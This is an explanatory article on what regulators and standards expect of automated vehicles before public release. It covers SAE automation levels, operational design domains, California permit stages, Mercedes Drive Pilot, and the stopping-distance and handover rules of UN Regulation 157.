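# Operational design domains, safety drivers and redundancy: what is expected of automated vehicles before public release

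## Who is driving, and what counts as release

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software can do all of the driving for at least part of a trip. The usual examples are robotaxis, campus shuttles, driverless freight trucks and private cars that drive themselves on certain roads. Before such a vehicle carries the public with nobody ready at the wheel, regulators, standards bodies and the industry expect its maker to state the conditions it was built for, test it on the road with a trained safety driver, fit backups for parts that might fail, argue in writing that it is safe enough, and get any legally required permits. Some of these expectations are law, others are voluntary standards, and some are only company practice.

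Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

### The driving task and its fallback

The dynamic driving task is SAE's name for the moment-to-moment work of driving. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of it, so a robotaxi passenger who types in an address is not driving. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task on a sustained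 basis. The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment.

Fallback is the response when normal driving cannot continue. Either something in the ADS or the vehicle has failed, or the vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions under which its maker designed the system to function. A person who performs the fallback may simply take the wheel and keep going. An ADS that performs it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition: a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. (UN texts of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition".)

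A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by pulling onto the shoulder, or by stopping in its lane of travel if the fault and the surroundings allow nothing better. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, uses the term "vehicle immobilization" when a driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. A stop can therefore be reportable in California even if it counts as a successful fallback under SAE's definitions.

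Driving and fallback are separate abilities. An ADS might handle a motorway traffic jam well but be unable to get itself to safety when a sensor fails. To perform the fallback, an ADS must still be working after the failure. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a safe stop; in another, a spare computing module takes over from a failed one. A maker who says its vehicle needs no human fallback is therefore committed to some redundancy. If the backup also fails, the vehicle can only bring itself to a controlled stop where it is, without the ADS. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback.

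### Levels, by who must act

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. The higher levels differ mainly in who must act when something goes wrong.

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who must act when something goes wrong | Where it works | Automated-vehicle permit in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
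| 2, partial | The driver | The driver, at once and without waiting for an alert | Limited conditions | No |
| 3, conditional | The ADS | A person, on an alert or an obvious vehicle fault | Limited conditions | Yes |
| 4, high | The ADS | The ADS | Limited conditions | Yes |
| 5, full | The ADS | The ADS | Wherever a typically skilled driver could cope | Yes |

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, need not watch the road but must stay receptive. SAE compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without monitoring it. For example, a Level 3 system that loses a radar sensor might ask the person to intervene, slow down, and keep driving for several seconds while he or she takes over. If a tyre bursts, however, the person has to react to the pull of the car whether or not the system issues an alert.

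At Level 4, nobody aboard has to respond to anything. A Level 4 motorway feature may prompt the passenger to take the wheel as the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A system that can usually do this but sometimes needs a human to perform the fallback is Level 3, even if that human sits in an office miles away. SAE therefore distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant might look through the cameras, see that the object in the lane is an empty bag, and tell the ADS that it can proceed, but the ADS still does the driving. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time, which SAE does not regard as automation.

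SAE warns against reading the levels as a score. A level means little unless one also knows the ODD. Level 4 people movers have run on enclosed courses at airports for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer.

An SAE level describes the role the manufacturer intended people to play, rather than what they actually do. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep therefore still counts as the fallback. SAE states that manufacturers assign levels according to design intent, and that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level.

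### Why Level 2 needs no permit

California law treats Level 2 and Level 3 systems differently. Its Vehicle Code, reproduced as amended in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), reserves the term "autonomous vehicle" for vehicles that meet J3016's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The definition excludes adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, traffic jam assist and similar systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Because a Level 2 system by definition needs that monitoring, a carmaker can sell one without an automated-vehicle permit, though ordinary vehicle law still applies.

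The governor signed AB 1777 on 27 September 2024, according to the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting's *Public Safety to Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate on CA Streets* (2024), but California had already defined autonomous vehicles as Level 3 to 5. A State Assembly committee listed that definition under existing law when it analysed the bill. The testing rule in California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) also excluded driver assistance that needs a person's "constant control or active monitoring".

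The logic is reasonable enough, because at Level 2 a licensed human is driving and the state already regulates human drivers. The weakness is that the boundary depends on the job the maker gives the human, regardless of how well humans do it. Two cars could steer themselves down the same road in much the same way, but only one would need a permit because the other's maker tells its customers to keep watching.

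SAE classifies a test vehicle by its intended production design, so a robotaxi prototype does not become Level 2 just because a safety driver is watching the road and can take over. If it did, a company could develop a driverless taxi on public streets without a permit by keeping a person in the seat. The DMV's rules follow the same principle. They cover vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and the presence of a person monitoring a test vehicle does not change its status.

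The DMV also does not have to accept the maker's stated level of automation. It may rely on any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage. This departs from SAE's scheme, in which the maker assigns the level, but it is hard to see an alternative when legal duties depend on it. It is less clear how the department would settle a dispute about design intent, since the rule gives examples of evidence but sets no threshold.

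The legal answer to "who is driving?" can also differ from the engineering one. California's statute defines the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Someone asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car is therefore the operator under California law, even though SAE classes that person as a passenger. SAE notes that its roles are technical rather than legal.

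### What "release" can mean

A company that announces a launch in a city may have taken any of several different steps, and California's rules distinguish between most of them.

1. Closed-course testing. Before using public roads, the maker must test under controlled conditions that simulate each intended ODD as closely as practicable, and reasonably determine that the vehicles are safe to operate there.
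2. Road testing with a safety driver, under a "drivered" testing permit. The safety driver sits in the driver's seat, supervises the ADS, and must be able to take over immediately.
3. Driverless testing, under a separate permit, with nobody required in the driver's seat.
4. Employee rides. California has no special permit for these. Whether staff ride before outsiders do, and for how long, is up to the company.
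5. Free public rides. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle as long as they pay no fare and the company receives no compensation for the ride.
6. Paid service. This needs a deployment permit from the DMV. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which the 2026 rules did not alter, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's note.
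7. Sale or lease to private owners. This also counts as deployment, with extra duties, because the company no longer chooses who sits in the car. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker must file a plan for educating users, and each user must accept an agreement covering the system's capabilities and restrictions before first using it. The maker must also keep the ADS off public roads until the owner's car has the required updates.

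California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release for the new rules, describes the same sequence for every manufacturer, from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing to an application to deploy, with a minimum mileage at each phase. The regulation itself is slightly looser, because it lets makers of passenger cars that still need a person in the driver's seat, such as Level 3 private cars, qualify to deploy on miles driven with a safety driver.

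The DMV defines deployment only as operation on public roads outside a testing programme, so a free ride could belong to either category, but a paid ride cannot be a test. Payment is a sensible dividing line for consumer protection but a poor guide to physical risk, because the same software drives a passenger in a driverless test car whether or not they pay. Pedestrians and other drivers encounter the vehicle from the second step onwards without being asked for consent at any step, and the larger change for them comes when the safety driver is removed.

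### Four sources of expectation

Binding law is the easiest source to recognise. In California it consists of the Vehicle Code and the DMV's regulations, and a company without the right permit may not operate.

Expert committees at bodies such as SAE, ISO and UL (an American safety-standards organisation) write consensus standards, which are not binding on their own. SAE describes the use of J3016 as "entirely voluntary" and says the document imposes no requirements, so it makes no sense to call a vehicle "non-compliant" with it.

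Guidance is advice from regulators or industry groups. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has published voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has published best practices on subjects such as safety drivers. Companies also set their own practices, such as carrying employees for some months before anyone else. A company can usually drop such a practice unless it has promised a regulator or partner to keep it.

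These sources overlap, because a voluntary standard gains force when a rule, a contract or a court refers to it. J3016 is the clearest example. The DMV copied its definitions of the dynamic driving task, fallback and minimal risk condition into the regulations almost word for word, and the legislature used its levels to define which vehicles need a permit. The statute refers to the standard "as may be revised", which on its face would let a future SAE committee change the scope of California law. The DMV's regulation cites only the April 2021 edition, but this difference has no effect for now because that edition is still SAE International's current one.

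Other rules refer to standards without naming them. A safety case in California must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices". Engineers will recognise the first two items as the subjects of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and a company that ignored both would have to justify that choice. If an insurer or a ride-hailing partner requires conformity with a standard by contract, departing from it is a breach. A court deciding a crash case may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, but it is not bound to follow the standard.

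The main practices are based on different combinations of these sources. The legal entries below are for California, and other jurisdictions require more or less.

| Practice | Binding law in California | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the ODD | Yes, in the application to deploy | SAE and ISO standards on terms and description |
| Responding to an ODD exit or a failure | The maker must describe the response | SAE definitions; company design |
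| Redundant vehicle systems | Only in part: driverless deployment needs a redundant communications network | ISO standards; company design |
| Safety drivers | Yes: driving record, training and permit | Industry guidance; company supervision |
| Taking the driver out in stages | Yes, for the order of permits | Company practice on employee rides and pace |
| Remote support | Yes: training and qualifications | SAE definitions; company practice |
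| Safety case | Yes, with every testing or deployment application | UL 4600 and ISO standards on content |

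## Specifying the conditions a vehicle is designed for

SAE International defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

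An ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in. The service area on a robotaxi company's map is only one of those conditions. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed for use on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. After dark, that vehicle is outside its ODD even if it is still on the base.

Each feature has exactly one operational design domain (ODD), however many conditions the ODD covers. A motorway feature that works by day and by night has one ODD that covers both. A car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two ODDs, one for each feature.

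SAE International notes that a maker may limit a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) for business reasons, such as revenue potential, as well as technical ones. If a robotaxi's ODD ends at the city boundary, an outsider cannot tell from the ODD alone whether the vehicle is unable to handle country roads or its owner expects few customers there.

### The design, the deployment area and the present moment

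The main international standard on operational design domains (ODDs) is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which covers the real conditions in the area where the vehicle will work, and from the current operational domain, which covers the conditions around the vehicle now.

Suppose a company designs a shuttle for rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour, and a seaside town wants to run it along the promenade. The 2.5 mm limit is part of the shuttle's ODD. The target operational domain includes the town's winter storms, whether or not the shuttle can handle them. If rain is falling at 6 mm an hour while the shuttle is running, that rain is part of the current operational domain, and the shuttle is outside its ODD.

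The standard is inconsistent about how the target domain relates to the ODD. ISO states that the target domain will often be larger, then that the ODD will generally include all of the target domain, and then that either may be larger. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) complained about this kind of problem, arguing that ambiguous terms in earlier definitions had caused numerous misunderstandings, and proposed formal definitions instead.

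In practice, the two sets usually overlap only in part. A vehicle that can drive in snow may work in a desert city where it never needs that ability. The conditions that matter for safety are those that the town has and the design does not cover. ISO expects the system to include measures against the resulting risk, and recommends that developers compare the ODD with the needs of the deployment area before deployment. A city council can also write the conditions it needs into a tender and ask which vehicles can meet them.

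### A shared list of attributes

Two companies' ODDs can be compared only if they use the same categories. BSI, the British standards body, published a common list of attributes, PAS 1883, in 2020. That list informed the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that standard, as BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains. The scope of BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes extra attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users, and detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time.

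In the United States, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a best practice in 2020 for describing an ODD. According to ASAM, a non-profit association that writes standards for automotive development tools, the guidance is meant to establish common terms and recommends a framework for applying them. Like J3016, all of these documents are voluntary.

ISO 34503 divides operating conditions into three branches.

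Scenery is everything with a fixed location. It includes zones (such as a geofenced area, a school zone or a port), the drivable area, junctions, special structures and temporary structures. The drivable area has six sub-branches: road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Things that change still count as scenery if they stay in one place, such as a traffic light or a bridge that lifts for ships.

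Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Weather includes temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. Connectivity is included because, like light, it can change suddenly, and some vehicles rely on a data link.

Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the automated vehicle itself. Irvine (2023) describes this branch of PAS 1883 as containing the overall behaviour of traffic and the vehicle's designated speed, so a vehicle's own top speed is part of its ODD.

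An ODD lists the conditions a vehicle is designed for, such as "pedestrians may be present". A scenario describes what particular road users do at a particular moment within those conditions, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus 20 metres ahead". Because of this distinction, a maker cannot make other people's good behaviour a condition of use. A city ODD may include or exclude pedestrians, but it cannot credibly include only "pedestrians who never cross on red".

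### Stating what is in and what is out

A list of attributes only provides the terms for describing conditions. The maker also has to state which values are acceptable, and the rules for doing so affect the result more than one might expect.

Under ISO 34503, an ODD that lists a broad attribute includes everything within it, so a maker who lists "rain" has included cloudbursts. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, which the standard defines as under 2.5 mm an hour, the ODD should give that figure. Likewise, everything inside a named zone is part of the ODD unless the maker explicitly excludes it.

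Attributes can also depend on each other. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A single speed limit would not capture this, nor would simply stating whether rain is allowed.

Boundaries may also include time. ISO allows a limit such as "up to two minutes of heavy rainfall". This helps because, under SAE International's definition, a brief change in conditions is not necessarily an ODD exit. For example, a Level 3 feature that requires visible lane lines might drive past a short worn stretch using its map and the car ahead, and hand control to the driver only when the lines disappear for longer. Without a stated duration, nobody outside the company could tell when the vehicle had left its ODD.

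The concept paper for OpenODD, a computer language for ODDs, describes two ways to treat conditions that an ODD does not mention. Permissive mode allows anything the author has not excluded, while restrictive mode forbids anything the author has not included. ASAM's example of the danger of permissive mode is an author who forgets to specify lane width and thereby declares that an ordinary car can drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide.

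Restrictive mode is the safer default because a condition left out by mistake reduces the operator's service instead of exposing the public to something untested. It also takes more work, and an operator whose vehicles keep stopping because harmless conditions were left out will be tempted to permit broad categories of conditions.

The finished language, OpenODD 1.0.0, appeared in April 2025. ASAM (2025) describes a data model that engineers can write in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in spreadsheets or in a language for describing test scenarios, and convert between these formats. It covers target and current operational domains as well as ODDs. The concept paper treats an ODD as a function that takes any situation and returns either "inside" or "outside". Software can then compare two versions of an ODD, search a library for scenarios that fall within it, or check whether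 its rules contradict each other.

A condition such as "visibility above 100 metres" can be precise enough for a computer to read even if the vehicle has no reliable way to measure visibility.

### A worked example: a city robotaxi

Consider an imaginary Level 4 robotaxi for the inner districts of a city. A short version of its ODD might look like this.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
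|---|---|---|
| Zone | A geofenced area of 60 square kilometres | Everywhere else, and the port inside the fence |
| Road type | Local, distributor and primary roads with limits up to 60 km/h | Motorways, slip roads, unpaved roads |
| Junctions | Intersections with or without signals; single-lane roundabouts | Railway level crossings; larger roundabouts |
| Surface | Paved, dry or wet | Ice, snow, standing water across the lane |
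| Roadworks | Lane shifts marked by cones or barriers | Works that send traffic into the opposing lane |
| Rainfall | Up to 8 mm an hour; more for at most 2 minutes | Anything heavier or longer |
| Visibility | At least 100 m | Less than 100 m, from any cause |
| Light | Daylight; darkness on lit streets | Darkness on unlit streets |
| Road users | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | Trams, processions |
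| Vehicle speed | Up to 60 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | Anything faster |

The thresholds should be justified. At 60 km/h the vehicle covers 16.7 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, a cautious figure for a wet road, it travels about 8 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, or 48 metres in total. Visibility of 100 metres is roughly double that. The margin allows for a sensor that recognises an obstacle late, but not for an oncoming car. A real maker would have to support each number with tests of its own sensors and brakes.

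The table looks fairly thorough, but ordinary city events soon cause trouble.

A power cut can turn off the traffic signals at an intersection. The table includes intersections with signals without specifying whether the signals work. Under ISO's rule for zones, the dark intersection is inside the ODD, so the vehicle has to be able to cross it, for instance by treating it as an all-way stop where local law requires that. In restrictive mode, one could argue that the intersection is outside the ODD because failed signals are not listed.

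The maker could make the ODD clearer by adding "working signals only", but this wouldn't make the street much safer. A power cut can put out the traffic signals across a whole district, so dozens of robotaxis might leave their ODD within the same minute and all look for somewhere to stop, just when other drivers need the junctions clear. It seems better to include unlit signals in the ODD and design the vehicles to handle them.

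A single "weather" attribute is not enough to specify an operational design domain. For example, if a blocked drain has left water across a lane an hour after the rain stopped, rainfall is zero, so only the surface entry excludes the flooded lane.

ISO requires attributes that allow the system to detect whether it is still within them. A limit of 10 cm of water would be objective, but a camera may be unable to distinguish 5 cm of brown water from 50 cm. "Standing water across the lane" is less precise than a depth but easier to detect, though it would cause some unnecessary detours around shallow puddles.

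**A police officer directing traffic.** An officer waves cars through a red light. An officer on foot arguably falls under pedestrians, which the table includes, but the vehicle has to obey the officer, unlike other pedestrians. The officer's presence is an ODD condition, while the hand signals and the vehicle's response belong to scenarios that the maker must test.

If the maker excludes officers directing traffic from the ODD, no geofence or weather forecast can keep the vehicle away from them, so it will detect that it has left its ODD when it is already at the junction. It must then reach a minimal risk condition by itself, perhaps by stopping in front of the officer. A remote assistant might help by confirming the path. In SAE's example of remote assistance, a vehicle encounters unannounced construction within its ODD and requests a route around it from a person, so needing advice does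 not by itself mean that a vehicle has left its ODD.

An excluded condition can still occur, so the maker must either keep the vehicle away from it or ensure that the vehicle can detect it and get out safely. A port is easy to exclude because its location is fixed, but a vehicle could encounter a police officer on any route.

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature for private cars, has a much narrower ODD. Drivers have ten seconds to take over, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026).

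The California DMV permitted Mercedes' Drive Pilot on highways in the Bay Area, the Central Valley, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego, and on Interstate 15 towards Nevada. It could operate at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) in daylight and good weather, according to IoT World Today's *Mercedes' 'Hands-off, Eyes-off' Tech OK'd in California*. The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and "weather conditions that are determined to impact performance of Drive Pilot".

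The German version had a top speed of 60 km/h in 2022 and later reached 95 km/h. T3's *This level 3 autonomous driving system can do 59 mph* reports from a test drive that the faster version worked only in the right-hand lane and behind another car. It handed control back to the driver when there was no car in front.

These limits remove most of the difficulties a robotaxi faces. A motorway has few traffic signals that could fail, and the permit explicitly excludes flooded roads. Digital Trends' *Mercedes Drive Pilot Test Drive* found that the early German version asked the driver to take over when it detected an emergency vehicle. This is a simple solution at Level 3 because a driver is there to take over. A robotaxi maker that copied the exclusion would still have to decide what the vehicle does without a driver.

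Short labels for a vehicle's operating conditions leave out much of the detail. In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters argued that ISO's scheme is too detailed for comparing products at a glance. They reduced it to five standard categories (country, road users, road type, weather and light, and speed) plus a space for special requirements, such as a vehicle ahead. Their code for a motorway feature might read "US, mixed traffic, highway, day and night, dry or wet, under 60 km/h".

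This code is handy, but it describes the American Drive Pilot poorly. The system's 64 km/h limit is just over the 60 km/h line, which puts it in the same class as a system capable of nearly 130 km/h. Its rain limit falls between "dry only" and "also wet". Such a code can sort products for a survey, but an engineer or regulator needs the full ODD.

Mercedes-Benz has since withdrawn the feature from its newest cars, including the facelifted S-Class and EQS released in 2026, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The company blamed weak demand and high production costs. In November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the company had moved to Level 3 too early, before it was of much use to everyday drivers, according to HT Auto's *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech*.

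The replacement is a Level 2 system that helps on city streets as well as motorways but needs the driver's constant attention. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, reports that selected owners in California would get early access in December 2026. According to Auto.cz, Mercedes-Benz still plans a Level 3 successor that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but it has no launch date.

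Customers were reluctant to pay for Drive Pilot because it was so seldom available. A maker in that position has a strong commercial reason to widen the ODD. The episode provides little evidence about whether Drive Pilot was safe.

### Why the list is never complete

The robotaxi table has ten attributes. Suppose each had only four possible values, such as no rain, light rain, moderate rain and heavy rain. The number of combinations would be 4 multiplied by itself ten times:

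4^10 = 1,048,576

A simulator that spent one minute on each combination of the table's ten attributes would need about two years. Adding connectivity, which the table omits, as an eleventh attribute with four values would raise that to eight years. These totals cover only static conditions. Each combination contains any number of scenarios, since a pedestrian may step out at 20 metres or at 21, alone or with a dog.

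*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) gives long lists of what validation has to consider, including objects, events, manoeuvres and faults as well as operating conditions. Koopman and Fratrik argue that a geofence and a weather limit fall far short of describing what an automated vehicle must cope with, because it has to handle these factors in combination.

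Engineers who favour scenario-based testing reply that testers don't need to try every combination. Some are impossible, such as snow at 30°C, and others are so rare or harmless that they deserve little effort. In ISO's method, testers start from the ODD, derive types of scenario from it, add the behaviour of other road users, including bad behaviour, and then fill in exact speeds and distances. They compare the resulting set with the ODD to look for gaps. They also test at and beyond the ODD's boundary, for example by checking that the system does not engage outside it.

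Software testers often try to cover every pair of attribute values rather than every full combination. Ten attributes with four values each give 720 such pairs, and a single test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. Many faults come from one or two conditions, but pairwise tests could easily miss a fault that requires three. For example, a camera might cope with any two of low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings, yet fail when all three coincide.

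The reply is also weaker against another kind of gap, an attribute that nobody thought to list. For example, no standard taxonomy has an entry for a lorry carrying traffic lights. ASAM accepts that the list of attributes can never be exhaustive and asks only for relative completeness, which means the author must classify every item on an agreed list as inside or outside the domain. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't address attributes missing from the list.

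ISO acknowledges that no practical operational design domain (ODD) covers everything in the target domain, and concludes that the vehicle needs a clear boundary and a fallback for when it crosses that boundary. However, a system that compares its surroundings with a list of conditions will not detect a departure involving a condition missing from the list. Makers can find missing conditions by driving in the deployment area and add them to the list, and ISO expects the ODD to change during development for reasons like this, but makers cannot show that the list is complete.

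### ODDs that are too narrow or too vague

A narrow operational design domain (ODD) is often good engineering, as with airport people movers. It becomes a problem when a maker narrows the written ODD but leaves the vehicle on the same streets.

After a collision with a cyclist in fog, the robotaxi company might raise the minimum visibility in its ODD from 100 metres to 150. This reduces the risk if the vehicles now stay in the depot on foggy mornings. If they keep driving in fog and are simply counted as "outside the ODD", the company's record of crashes inside the ODD improves, but the vehicles are no safer. A company could exclude any other difficult condition in the same way, and with enough exclusions it could claim a perfect record within an ODD that its vehicles were rarely in.

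One way to check whether an ODD fits the target area is to record how often vehicles leave the ODD there, and what they do then. A robotaxi's ODD fits its city if the vehicle leaves it once in 10,000 km, but not if it leaves every 20 km, however well it drives in between. ISO's separation of the ODD from the target domain makes this check possible, but ISO 34503 sets no acceptable exit rate, and its scope excludes requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes.

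Vague limits are harder to defend. The Drive Pilot permit excludes weather that affects the system's performance, which is close to circular because it defines suitable weather by whether the system works in it. This is understandable as a catch-all behind specific limits, since no regulator can list every kind of weather. But the DMV's public statement gives no figure for "heavy rain", another term in the permit, so a driver could not use it to predict whether the system would engage, nor could an investigator use it to decide whether the system should have disengaged.

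A vague ODD can also undermine a testing rule. The California DMV requires a maker to certify 50,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before deploying most kinds of vehicle. If the ODD specifies rain of up to 8 mm an hour, an official can ask how many of those miles were driven in rain of 6 to 8 mm an hour. But if it specifies only "suitable weather", 50,000 dry miles might be enough.

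An exact limit doesn't guarantee that the vehicle has been tested up to it. A maker could state a rainfall limit of 8 mm an hour without having tested the vehicle above 3 mm an hour. The number would still be useful because outsiders could check it against the test records.

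## Detecting that conditions have changed, and stopping safely

A written operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the vehicle can detect that it is about to leave the ODD. If fog begins to thicken around a Level 4 robotaxi on a freeway at 65 mph (29 metres per second), its automated driving system (ADS) has to estimate how far its sensors reach, compare that distance with a limit, act with some margin to spare, choose a place to stop and get there. Somebody then has to recover the car, and any of these steps can fail independently of the others.

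### What the map shows and what the sensors must find

An ADS can check some conditions before a trip begins. The service area, the road types along the route and the time of sunset are all on a map or in an almanac, so the operator can refuse a trip that would break those limits. The car has to detect other conditions on the way, such as fog, standing water or a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

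The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, similarly distinguishes between planned and unplanned events. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. Its examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and approaching emergency vehicles.

Operators can move some conditions from one group to the other. If a highway agency publishes its overnight lane closures, the operator can put them on the map and route cars around them. This works only if the list is complete and the road crew keeps to it.

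Some conditions are harder to measure than others. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins attributes ODD limits to conditions that can impair either the sensors, such as low sun, or the vehicle's own performance, such as ice that lengthens its stopping distance. An ADS can monitor the reach of its sensors fairly directly, without working out whether fog, spray or dirt has shortened it. Grip is harder to measure before the car brakes or a wheel slips. A working draft from the European Commission (2021) proposed limits on rainfall, fording depth and visual range in fog. Of these, fording depth is the hardest to check from a moving car.

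In our fog example, the ADS might compare the distance at which it first detects each road sign with the sign's position on the map. The UN regulation requires a continuous self-check of this kind. One example it gives is confirming that, since the car started, the system has detected at least one object as far away as the maker's declared range. This check is difficult on an empty road, because a lack of distant detections could mean that nothing is there or that fog is hiding something.

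### Deriving a speed limit from sight distance

The limit itself comes from the distance a car needs to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the distance covered while braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road, the robotaxi at 29 m/s needs:

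29 × 0.5 + 29²/(2 × 4) = 14.5 + 105.1 ≈ 120 m

If the sensors can reliably detect a stationary obstacle only within 100 metres, the car is going too fast and must slow down or leave the road. Solving the formula for speed gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a given sight distance.

| Sight distance | Highest speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 2 m/s² (slippery road) |
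|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 105 km/h (65 mph) | 75 km/h (47 mph) |
| 100 m | 95 km/h (59 mph) | 68 km/h (43 mph) |
| 60 m | 72 km/h (45 mph) | 52 km/h (32 mph) |
| 30 m | 49 km/h (30 mph) | 36 km/h (22 mph) |

Road grip matters as much as fog, because a single visibility limit for all road surfaces would be either unsafe on slippery roads or needlessly strict on dry ones.

The UN regulation sets minimum detection ranges on the same principle, but assumes braking of 5 m/s². A system approved for 100 km/h must detect objects at least 90 metres ahead, and one approved for 130 km/h must detect them at least 150 metres ahead. At 70 km/h and above, these figures closely match the formula with a half-second reaction time. A car cannot brake this hard on every surface, so the regulation also requires the system to lower its maximum speed when its actual detection range or braking ability falls.

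Slowing down in fog makes a robotaxi safer only up to a point. At 30 mph on a freeway, it could stop for anything 30 metres ahead, but human drivers might come up behind it at twice its speed. A freeway ODD therefore needs a minimum speed as well as a maximum, and when fog forces the car below that minimum, it has to leave the freeway.

### Acting before the limit

A car that reacts only when its estimate of sight distance falls to 120 metres reacts too late. If the estimate can be 15% too high, the ADS should start slowing when it falls to 138 metres, because the true distance may already be 120. The fog may also thicken while the car slows. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from 65 mph to 45 mph takes about four and a half seconds, and the car travels about 110 metres in that time.

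The engineers also need a separate threshold for speeding up again. With a single threshold, a car in patchy fog would keep braking and accelerating as its visibility estimate wavered around 138 metres. The engineers might require 170 metres of visibility for a full minute before the car returns to 65 mph. These figures are illustrative, and a maker would have to derive its own from the measured errors of its sensors and from how quickly fog forms where its cars drive.

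A large margin makes the service less useful, since cars will slow or stop in conditions they could have handled. A maker that adjusts the margin in response to customer complaints will tend to shrink it, and may not find out that the margin is too small until a car meets an obstacle in fog.

### Level 3: asking a person to take over

If the car in the fog has a Level 3 system, it can prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, under rules set out in UN Regulation 157. The version now in force, the 01 series of amendments, allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The original version allowed only 60 km/h and mainly covered traffic-jam assistance, according to *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Any system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself during an emergency stop. Going by the summaries in *UN R157* (2022) from GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle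 rules, later supplements up to June 2025 did not change the speed cap or the handover times. Further changes, due for a vote in March 2027, concern approval procedures and safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

The handover begins with a "transition demand", a visual warning together with a sound or a vibration. If the driver has not responded within four seconds, the system must escalate the warning and include something the driver can feel. The ADS keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. If the driver still has not responded, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring the car to a standstill. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing so, unless there is a severe failure.

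At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the regulation's intended maximum deceleration for the manoeuvre in normal circumstances. For a planned event, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit.

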